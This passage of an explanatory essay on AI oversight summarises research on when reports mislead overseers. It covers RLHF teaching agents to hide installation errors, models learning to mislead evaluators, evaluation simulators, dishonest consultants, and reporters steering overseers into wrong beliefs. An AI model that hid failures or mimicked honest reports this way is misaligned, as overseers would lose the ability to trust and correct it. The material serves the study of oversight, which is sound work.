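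In the deploy-or-hold example, Ko's rule can make the overseer lose a useful reporter. Suppose q is 0.2, so that reading the labels correctly is worth 0.36 per job. About one in eight jobs labelled "sound" turns out to be flawed, and each one multiplies the Bayes factor by 3.4. With a threshold α of 10, two flawed jobs in the first two deployments would make her distrust the labels permanently. This is uncommon, because the Bayes factor does not rise or fall on average when the announced strategy is true, and a standard inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches α to 1/α, or 10 per cent here.

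Ko finds that full disclosure never triggers the switch, because every observation is at least as likely under an honest strategy as under the uninformative one. So if buyers lose trust easily, a patient seller does better with a fully honest test, even though it then sells to only 30 per cent of buyers per period instead of 60. The threat of permanent distrust can make a reporter more honest, but only if the reporter wants the overseer to take the revealing action.

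The threat disappears when the reporter prefers the non-revealing action. Ko's example is a traffic authority that puts up a warning sign whenever the police are enforcing the speed limit, and on 3/7 of the occasions when they aren't. Drivers slow down when they see the sign, so they never find out whether the police were there. When they see no sign, they speed and never get caught, so neither case gives them a reason to doubt the signs.

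An overseer who chooses between auditing an AI system's work and accepting it unchecked is in a similar position if flaws rarely show by themselves, because auditing is then the action that reveals them. Too much trust lasts because it leads her to skip the audits that would have exposed the false reports. If she is too suspicious, she audits, and the results correct her.

Such a bias can also leave the overseer earning less than she would without reports. Suppose that 80 per cent of the work is sound and the overseer's prior matches this, so without reports she would deploy everything and earn 0.2 per job. An over-cautious reporter flags all of the flawed work and four in five of the sound jobs. The overseer takes its labels literally, though she is willing to revise her estimate of how much of the work is sound. She deploys the 16 per cent of jobs labelled "sound", and all of them go well.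 She holds the rest and never learns that most of them were fine. Her records are consistent with an honest reporter whose work is mostly flawed, and she earns 0.16 per job. She also comes to believe that without the reports she would have to hold everything, so she thinks they add 0.16 per job when they actually reduce her earnings by 0.04.

### When a wrong model survives comparison with the right one

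Most of these overseers have so far kept to one model, but people also switch models. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) examines which wrong models would survive such switching. In her framework, which Ko borrows, a decision-maker acts on one model at a time and switches to a competitor when the Bayes factor in the competitor's favour exceeds a threshold α. A model *persists* if there is a positive probability that the decision-maker eventually settles on it permanently.

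A wrong model can persist against any competitor, including the correct one, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it has a stable *self-confirming equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the decision-maker's belief predicts exactly what she observes given the actions she takes, though it may be quite wrong about actions she doesn't take. The equilibrium is stable if someone who used only this model would have a positive probability of eventually taking only the equilibrium's actions. The second condition is that her prior within the model gives the beliefs behind such equilibria a probability above 1/α. If the probability is lower, the model may fit so badly at first that she drops it before reaching an equilibrium.

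Ba illustrates the first condition with an artist who doesn't know the demand for his work and is wrong about his own talent. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, with a true talent of 1 and a true demand of 2. Effort can be 0, 1 or 2, and he dislikes it enough that the best choice is 1. If he thinks his talent is 2, disappointing sales make him think that demand is weak, and he works less. With no effort he sells 2 on average, as he would expect if demand were 1, and no effort is the best choice at that demand. His wrong model therefore fits everything he sees. If he thinks his talent is 0, an effort of 1 makes him think demand is 4, and the best choice would then be an effort of 2. But an effort of 2 makes him think demand is 3, and the best choice would then be an effort of 1. No single level of demand fits both, and he eventually abandons this model for the correct one, however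 reluctant he is to switch.

The overseer who deploys 5/9 of the jobs is like the underconfident artist. Her model never fits, so she can keep it only as long as she considers no alternative. If she compared it with the truth, which is that the reporter always writes "sound", each job would nearly double the odds in favour of the truth, and eleven typical jobs would take them past 1,000 to 1. The overseer who thinks an honest reporter's labels are random is like the overconfident artist. Her model exactly predicts what she sees, so the correct model can do no better. Her model contains only one possibility, which therefore has a prior probability of 1, and the second condition holds for any threshold. The overseer who trusts the over-cautious reporter also has a model that fits perfectly in the end. She can keep it against any competitor if her prior gave enough weight to the possibility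 that only 16 per cent of the work is sound, which means more than 5 per cent if the threshold is 20.

Ba finds that some wrong models are more likely to persist than correct ones, because simple models with few possibilities have more concentrated priors. For example, when people follow the news without fully recognising its reporting bias, an extreme two-sided view of politics can outlast the correct, more complex view. Lowering the threshold for switching models doesn't necessarily help, because it also makes people quicker to abandon a correct model after bad luck.

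An earlier version of the paper, Ba's *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, applies the theory to investing. Extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, so they never see evidence against their pessimism, while extremely optimistic ones trade and gradually learn what the market is like. Pessimism is therefore more likely to last than optimism, and the suspicion of an overseer who always holds can last for the same reason.

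An overseer might protect herself by being cautious about all of her models at once. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) analyses a decision-maker who fears that the true model is missing from her list and hedges against this. Her fear fades if one of her models explains past observations well. This caution would help the overseer in the 5/9 example, whose model keeps failing. It would help less in a self-confirming equilibrium, where the overseer's observations never contradict her model.

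A reporter may try to steer the overseer into the wrong model. Ko describes a working paper by Ba, Dmitriev, Hang and Papazyan, *Strategically controlling world-views* (2025), in which a receiver does not know whether the sender is biased. She again uses the Bayes factor to compare the correct model, in which the sender is biased and discloses selectively, with a wrong one, in which he is unbiased and discloses everything. The biased sender tries to get her to settle on the wrong model in the long run. An AI system with the same aim would have to choose reports that look like those of an honest system, even when other reports would suit it better.

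### When a correct model is not enough

An overseer may never learn what a strategic reporter's messages mean, even if it considers every possible strategy and applies Bayes' rule without error. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies receivers who get an unlimited number of messages about a single question before they act, with no feedback on outcomes until then. The sender receives private signals about the answer, each correct with a known probability, and sends a message after each one. The receivers know neither the answer nor the sender's motives.

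For example, suppose an overseer must decide whether a new AI system is safe to release, and the system itself reports the results of a long series of tests, each of which is right 75 per cent of the time. If the system reports truthfully, about 75 per cent of the results will be favourable if it is safe and 25 per cent if it is not. A system that seeks approval whether or not it is safe can ignore the tests and report favourable results 75 per cent of the time. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a *mimicking* equilibrium. The overseer can then rule out a system that is truthful and unsafe, but more results won't help her distinguish the other three combinations of motive and safety, because all three produce the same share of favourable reports.

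The whole series gives the overseer only as much information as one report from the reporter in the deploy-or-hold example. If she thinks the system is truthful with probability λ, she expects a favourable series with certainty when the system is safe and with probability 1 − λ when it is not, so 1 − λ takes the place of q. With a prior of 0.6 and λ = 0.8, her belief that the system is safe rises to 0.88 and stays there. If λ is accurate, the series can't harm her on average. But if she sets λ at 0.8 when no system of this kind is truthful, she approves everything and loses 0.6 per decision, and more messages won't correct her belief.

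In a *mirroring* equilibrium, the other type of sender wants the receivers to choose wrongly and reverses every signal. A series with 75 per cent favourable results then means either that the system is safe and the sender truthful, or that the system is unsafe and the sender lying. With the same prior and λ, the overseer's belief that the system is safe settles at 0.86. If she thought the two types equally likely, it would stay at 0.6. Receivers with different views of the sender can therefore see the same unlimited evidence and still disagree, even when the sender is truthful.

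Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to learn the true answer after reading the messages. Both equilibria still exist, because only some receivers check, and some of those check needlessly. If senders also want receivers to think they are good, mirroring is possible in fewer cases and fully informative messages are possible in more. In other cases, however, this concern leaves only equilibria in which the messages convey nothing. A policymaker who wants to protect receivers may prefer to limit the number of messages, since a longer series makes it easier for a sender with bad motives to convince them.

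## When the overseer's judgments train the reporter

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, the sender has its motives from the start, whereas an AI system gets its motives, or whatever plays their part, from training. Developers often train the system on people's judgments of its work. If the overseer supplies those judgments, her wrong model of its incentives affects its training as well as her own decisions, because she rewards the system for whatever she misreads favourably.

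In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and choose the one they prefer. An algorithm fits a reward function to these choices and then trains the system to score well on it.

Suppose the overseer in the deploy-or-hold example is credulous and never inspects the work. She rates each job 1 if she believes it is sound and 0 if she doesn't. The system's q starts at 0.2, so she earns 0.36 per job. But she rates a flawed job 1 if the system labels it "sound" and 0 if the system labels it "flawed", so training on her ratings pushes q towards 1, where she loses 0.6 per job. An overseer who reads the labels backwards would train the system to label everything "flawed", and she would then deploy everything and lose the same 0.6 per job.

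### What the ratings reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent when the person rating it sees only part of what it did. The agent's work produces a sequence of states s, and the overseer sees an observation o of it, such as a log file. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o, and it can be any belief, rational or not. The return G(s) is the total value to her of what actually happened. The return as it looks to her is

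G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), with the sum running over all sequences s′, where o is what she observes when s occurs.

In the paper's model, the overseer compares two observations and is more likely to choose the one from which she expects the higher return. Given enough comparisons, an algorithm can work out the differences in expected return from how often she chooses each observation. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it credits s with the value she gives to the observation s produced. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data therefore favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs. She wants the policy with the highest J, the average of G.

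The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
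- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. It gives the overseer a more accurate impression, but at too high a price. Their example is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise J_obs, the average return human evaluators infer from what they observe, then the trained policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to evaluators and they overestimate its return by more. It shows overjustification if it achieves less true return but evaluators underestimate that return by less.

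1. For any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J.
2. The trained policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger.
3. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, or its underestimation error lower, or both. With a higher J_obs, the former is deceptive inflation. With a lower J, the latter is overjustification.

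The theorem classifies the failures but doesn't predict how large or common they are. It applies whether or not the agent intends anything, since the definitions refer only to the overseer's errors and the policy's scores.

### The hidden installation error

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which adds 1 to the user's payoff. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card. Success adds another 10, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. The user dislikes having failures hidden, so a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r. The numbers below use r = 1.

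If the log records the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. If the user assigns probability h to a hidden failure when she sees this log, its expected value to her is 1 − 6h. The table shows each policy's true value and average rating, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy after the drivers | True value (J) | Rating if h = 0.5 | Rating if h = 0.9 |
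|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | Install and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | Install and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the installation succeeds half the time, the agent should attempt it and log any errors. But if h, the user's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, is 0.5, hiding errors gets a better rating, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and the user overestimates the policy's value by 1.5 on average. The user values a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at 1 − 6h, so hiding gets a better rating whenever h is below 5/6. This threshold assumes that r, the extra penalty for a hidden failure, is 1. For other values of r, it is 5 ÷ (5 + r). If the user minds hidden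 failures much more, with r at 45, a suspicion of only 10 per cent is needed to discourage them.

When the installation succeeds one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers. A suspicious user (h = 0.9) rates the silent log at −4.4 because it looks like a hidden failure. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, with full logging, to show that it has hidden nothing. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 worse off than if the agent had stopped. In the deploy-or-hold example, an overseer who discounted reports too heavily never fell below the baseline. Here the user's suspicion does harm because it changes what the agent does.

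No value of h leads RLHF to the right policy when the chance of success is this low. An agent that stops always produces a silent log. An agent that hides its errors produces the same log when it fails and a visible success when it doesn't, so its average rating is always higher. Lang and colleagues show that this holds whenever the chance of success is above zero and below one third. They also trained reward models on a simulated user's choices, with the chance of success set to one half, and found that the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

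In a companion example, a successful installation leaves a silent log, and the agent can add a verbose log that proves the success but annoys the user. If the user is optimistic that a silent log means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation, since a silent log already gets a good rating. If she is pessimistic, RLHF trains it to write the verbose log. When the installation succeeds half the time and the verbose log carries a penalty of 1, the trained behavior switches at the point where she assigns a 30 per cent probability to a silent log meaning success.

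Sometimes no way of rating the observations leads training to select the best action. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, two of which usually produce results that look the same. The better of these two is the best of the three, but it occasionally produces the third action's result instead. If the user rates the shared appearance above the third action's result, training selects the worse of the two actions, because it produces that appearance every time. If she rates it lower, training selects the third action.

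### An overseer who knows the policy

In these examples the user interprets a silent log the same way whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that she knows the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its failures. She can then be sure from a silent log that the installation failed, so she values it at −5, and the policy's average rating drops from 4.5 to its true value of 3. RLHF would then select the policy that logs errors, which averages 3.5.

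Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the user knows the policy and how the environment works, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, her average rating, J_obs, equals the policy's true expected return, J. This is because her beliefs average back to her prior, as in Blackwell's proof. She could even rate the policy correctly without observing anything. A limited view therefore inflates the average rating only if she also has a wrong belief about what the agent does or how its environment works.

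Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and training makes them harder to meet because it keeps changing the policy. Their result also concerns a policy's average rating, whereas RLHF compares individual outputs. Suppose the overseer in the deploy-or-hold example always knows the current q and rates each job by the probability that it is sound. At q = 0.2, she gives 0.88 to jobs labelled "sound" and 0 to the others, for an average of 0.6. At q = 1, she gives every job 0.6. The average is the same at every value of q. But at q = 0.2, a flawed job gets 0.88 if it is labelled "sound" and 0 if it is labelled "flawed", so an algorithm that reinforces the higher-rated label still pushes q up. Eventually the labels carry no information, and her correct model leads her to hold every job, which leaves her at the baseline.

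The analysis also assumes that what the user observes depends only on the state of the environment and not on the AI's statements. Lang and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails, in which a system manages a user's assets and tells her they are growing when they are not. An agent has more freedom in a written summary than in a log, because it can describe any outcome, including one where it completed a task it never finished. The incentive to mislead is probably at least as strong in summaries, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

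### An early test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's arguments and programs more misleading. In the question-answering task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

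For programming, they used a DeepSeek model of the same size. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average. Evaluators' judgments correlated more strongly with the simple reward (0.59) than with correctness (0.49).

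Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version they were judging.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
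|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval of wrong outputs (percentage points) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that were partly wrong but passed the evaluators' tests. A method that almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance here.

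The experiment had no group that judged the questions without the model's argument, so it doesn't directly measure a no-report baseline. But choosing between two answers at random gives an error rate of 50 per cent, and evaluators did worse than that after RLHF with the task-specific reward, which suggests that the arguments were harmful reports. The time limits probably contributed to the errors. Training used automatic substitutes for the evaluators' judgments. The models were small even for 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current systems.

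### Allowing for the overseer's beliefs

Developers could try to correct for wrong beliefs that distort the reward. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that an algorithm with accurate information about what the evaluators believed could treat their praise as praise for grasping.

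Lang and colleagues' earlier paper shows how this would work if B were known exactly. The algorithm looks for a return function that would produce the overseer's choices, given her beliefs. Several may fit equally well, because her choices determine the return function only up to a constant and what the paper calls the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that could come from changing the rewards of individual states and that average to zero under her beliefs after every observation.

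In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the user thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees a success. An algorithm can then infer from her choices only that their average value is 10. Values of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 30 for a success with suppressed errors and −10 for a success with full logging. An algorithm that chose the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs. The companion example has no such ambiguity.

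Lang and colleagues tested the corrected algorithm on a simulated user in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the corrected algorithm found it in three. Ambiguity explains the corrected algorithm's one failure, and they attribute one of its successes to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem.

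When there is no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the overseer's beliefs does limited damage. If the error in the assumed B has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ × (size of the true return) × Q,

where Q depends on B but not on ρ. The inferred return therefore gets closer to the true one as the model improves. But Q can be large when B is close to creating an ambiguity.

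In the companion example, a success with a silent log is worth 5 more than stopping. If the user gives success a probability of 0.5 when she sees a silent log, she rates the log 2.5 above stopping. An algorithm that assumes her probability is 0.45 infers that a silent success is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.45, or about 5.6. If her true probability is 0.05 and the algorithm assumes 0.10, the error is still five percentage points, but the inferred value is 0.25 ÷ 0.10, or only 2.5. A success with a verbose log is worth 4, so the algorithm would train the agent to write verbose logs again.

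Nobody has an exact B for a real overseer, and it would differ from person to person. People also don't assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is correct. In their model, the overseer's rating of an observation is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate the features. For example, if she thinks that code is correct exactly when it is readable, the algorithm can learn only the combined value of correctness and readability from her ratings. It could separate the two if she believed that some code was correct but hard to read.

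Lang and Forré also show that developers can do without her exact features by using a broader model that *covers* her model, meaning that it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that hers allows. If the broader model also leaves no ambiguity, it can replace the true one. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain her features in some combination. The proposal is preliminary, and it moves the problem of misspecification to the developers, who now need a good enough model of the overseer.

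Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the overseer ask the agent about things she can't see. This helps only if the agent answers honestly.

### Rewarding true answers

In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name *eliciting latent knowledge* to the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that rewarding answers for appearing true cannot guarantee that the system will do this.

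They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. A *robustly capable* agent follows the best policy for its reward in every situation that could arise. Under the conditions of their theorem, such an agent's honest and truthful answers are the same when it has enough information to identify the truth, so rewarding true answers would reward honesty. But developers can only reward answers that their evaluator judges to be true.

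Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes*, meaning that the agent can tell from what it sees that her most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The agent earns its reward by matching her verdict, so the best policy is to give the answer she would believe. They call an agent with this policy an *evaluation simulator*. Mistakes the agent can't predict need not have this effect.

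Their main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator differ only when the evaluator is wrong, so during training they give the same answers and earn the same rewards. If the training method cannot favour one capable agent over another, it may produce either.

In the deploy-or-hold example, suppose the training jobs contain only flaws that the overseer can find herself. An evaluation simulator then labels every job correctly, and its record gives her good reason to trust it. Later, a share f of the flawed jobs have flaws that she would miss. Of the flawed jobs, the simulator labels exactly those "sound", so its q equals f, and trusting it harms her if f is above one half. The label only matches what she would have concluded from her own inspection, although she thinks it shows what the system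 knows.

Rewarding accurate reports doesn't remove the difficulty. Economists have designed auctions and scoring rules that make it profitable for people to reveal what they know. Friedl and colleagues point out that these rely on a reward for each answer, whereas developers want a trained system to keep answering honestly after the rewards stop.

The results assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one of those variables, and that the agent is right about what it directly observes. The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except its reward, and that the best policy changes with circumstances. Friedl and colleagues regard some of their assumptions as optimistic, and more realistic ones could make the problem harder.

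The main theorem's most important assumption is that the training method is indifferent between policies that score equally well. The theorem shows that training can produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training methods may favour some equally scoring policies over others, and the proof doesn't show whether they favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the agent's behaviour, such as feedback based on its internal representations.

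## What experiments with human and model judges show

The theory describes when a report can harm an overseer, but only experiments can show whether this happens to real people and models. In a full test, some participants have to decide without the report. Otherwise, experimenters can't tell whether the report made the others' decisions worse or they only used it less well than they could have. The experimenters also have to know what participants believe about the adviser's incentives, preferably by telling some the truth and misleading the rest. Without this, they can't tell whether a loss came from a wrong model of the adviser or from carelessness.

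### An adviser that is wrong half the time

Many experiments on overseeing AI use a set-up called *consultancy*. A judge (the overseer) has to choose between two answers to a question and can talk to one consultant (the reporter), who knows more than she does. The experimenters pick at random which answer the consultant defends, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time.

Because the choice is random, the consultant's recommendation alone carries no information, and the judge can learn only from the consultant's arguments and evidence. A judge who accepts every recommendation is right half the time, the same as if she guessed. Consultancy can therefore reduce her accuracy only if she would have done better than chance on her own.

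Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a worst case of RLHF and a baseline for debate, in which two experts defend opposite answers. Their judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The experts had the full text and could show the judges short verified quotations from it. Some experts were people, many of them competitive debaters, and the others were copies of GPT-4.

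| Judges' accuracy | Human experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy, overall | 74% | 80% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | about 88% | 74% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

(The figure of 88 per cent assumes that human consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often.)

No judges in the study worked without an expert. Before hearing any arguments, however, they nearly always gave each answer a probability close to one half, so on their own they would have been right about half the time. Compared with that baseline, both kinds of consultant improved the judges' accuracy.

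The results with GPT-4 are also evidence that judges did not simply believe the consultant. They accepted its answer 74 per cent of the time when it was right and 13 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they were more accurate when it was dishonest. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly and that catching it in a lie settled the question, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove the judge's doubts. Dishonest human consultants were better at deception and persuaded judges of the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. About half of the judges' mistakes with human consultants involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest one.

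Accuracy alone makes consultancy look better than it was, because it ignores how sure the judges were. The judges gave a probability for each answer, and their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right one, minus 0.05 for each extra round of discussion. They averaged −1.24 with human consultants and −1.16 with GPT-4, both worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50 per cent without consulting anyone.

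The penalty for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of this. Without it, their scores would still have been close to −1, because confident mistakes lose many points under logarithmic scoring. A judge who is right 74 per cent of the time scores −0.83 if she always states 74 per cent, but −1.18 if she always states 95 per cent. The consultants therefore helped judges who only had to pick an answer, but did little or nothing for judges who also had to estimate how likely it was to be right.

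The same 19 people served as both experts and judges, so the judges presumably knew that a consultant might be defending the wrong answer. A mistaken idea of the consultant's role is therefore unlikely to explain their overconfidence.

Non-expert judges did not become more accurate with a much stronger consultant, Claude Opus 4.5, in an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each judge answered before and after the session, and accuracy went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, a difference well within chance. A judge who always believed the consultant would average 50 per cent, as would one who ignored the consultant and guessed, so these averages can't distinguish between the two. The consultant also had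 no hidden text to quote from, which may explain part of the contrast with the earlier study.

Consultancy can also make people more confident in a wrong answer they already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. When judges with mainstream views were wrong both before and after a consultancy, their confidence rose by 20.0 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent after a debate.

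Language models can be more trusting as judges than the people who judged GPT-4 in the first study. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4 Turbo sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, GPT-4 Turbo must have accepted at least 44 per cent of the wrong answers. They then trained GPT-4 Turbo on human judgments so that it would start from even odds that the consultant was right. Even with this better-calibrated judge, training the consultant to be more persuasive did not make the judgments more accurate.

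### Judges who could have answered alone

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared consultancy with direct answering, a true no-report baseline in which the judge sees the question but gets no advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant, and four language models of varying strength were the judges. The judge's prompt stated that the consultant "argues for the correct or incorrect answer". It did not give the odds of each or mention that the consultant's own instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty".

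The effect of the consultant depended on the task:

- **Questions with images.** The judge was significantly less accurate with a consultant than without one. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was both judge and consultant here.
- **Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge.** Judge and consultant had the same information. For the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini 1.5 Pro, even debate gave lower accuracy than direct answering. Consultancy did worse than debate on these tasks, so the consultant probably lowered the accuracy of both judges.
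- **Reading questions.** Only the consultant saw the article, so the judge had little to go on alone and more to gain from advice. Every judge still did best when it could read the article itself.

By Blackwell's theorem, a judge who interpreted the arguments correctly could not have lost accuracy on average. Some of these judges lost accuracy even though the prompt had warned them that the consultant might be wrong. An accurate warning is therefore not enough if the judge can't tell how much to doubt a particular argument. Part of the loss may also come from models having less practice at judging than at answering questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is true of debates, and it could also be true of consultancies.

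A consultant assigned a random answer to defend is less reliable than most real advisers. In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends its own answer. Gemini's own answer was right on 88 per cent of the reading questions, 84 per cent of the questions without hidden information and 71 per cent of those with images. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. A judge who always accepts such a consultant's answer is right as often as the consultant, so accepting every answer lowers accuracy only when the judge would have been right more often alone.

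Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, saw a similar pattern with newer models. Their judges saw a programming problem or logic puzzle along with a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. When the stronger model also argued for its solution, the judges agreed with it more often, whether or not it was right. Such judges would give a model in training more reward for incorrect solutions as well as correct ones.

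### People who know that the AI is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, reported in *Confirmation bias*, with people who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI's own answers were right on three questions in four, so this description was accurate. It covered the AI's reliability but not its incentives, so the experiments show how people use advice when they know roughly how often it is wrong.

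The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then gave a final answer. Half also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. Half knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the AI proved useful.

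Talking to the AI raised participants' average accuracy from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting its answer. The bonus made no significant difference. Participants who read arguments for both options were not significantly more accurate overall, but they moved less towards the AI's answer and were more often right when it was wrong.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's own answer was wrong on exactly one question per participant, or 192 cases in all. Participants got 72 of these right, or 37.5 per cent, so they must have been right on about 82 per cent of the other questions. If their first answers were equally good on both kinds of question, talking to the AI raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by 17.5 points where it was wrong. The advice would then do harm on average only if a mistake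 on a question the AI got wrong mattered at least 4.7 times as much as a mistake on one it got right. An overseer could face such stakes if, for example, the AI tends to fail on unusual cases and those cases are the dangerous ones.

Recchia and colleagues examined how participants got the 72 questions right. In 20 cases, the AI supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is wrong in a consistent way.

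The second experiment gave 106 freelancers more time and a way to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

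As a no-report baseline, another ten people did the research without help from an AI and were right on 73 per cent of the questions. Participants who saw GPT-4's answer were right on 74 per cent, and those who also got research suggestions were right on 73 per cent. On average, the AI's answer neither helped nor harmed people who could look things up for themselves. The comparison is rough, because the experimenters did not assign the ten people at random and their accuracy ranged from 50 to 90 per cent. Given that spread, the true average for unaided people could plausibly be between about 64 and 82 per cent.

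The one-sided argument seems to have affected how people did their research. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer after checking it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among later participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants became more confident in the argument's conclusion whenever they found support for any one of its claims.

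Difficult questions could produce the same pattern without any bias. If online sources are misleading on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong, careful research would also raise people's confidence in the wrong answer. The research helped somewhat, since participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The AI's suggestions about what to look up did not improve accuracy, perhaps because experts judged only about 40 per cent of them likely to be useful.

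Recchia and colleagues think an overseer could show the same bias before she reads any report. If she can guess what the AI would claim, for instance that it shares its developers' goals, and knows that the AI is usually right, she may begin her investigation leaning towards that conclusion.

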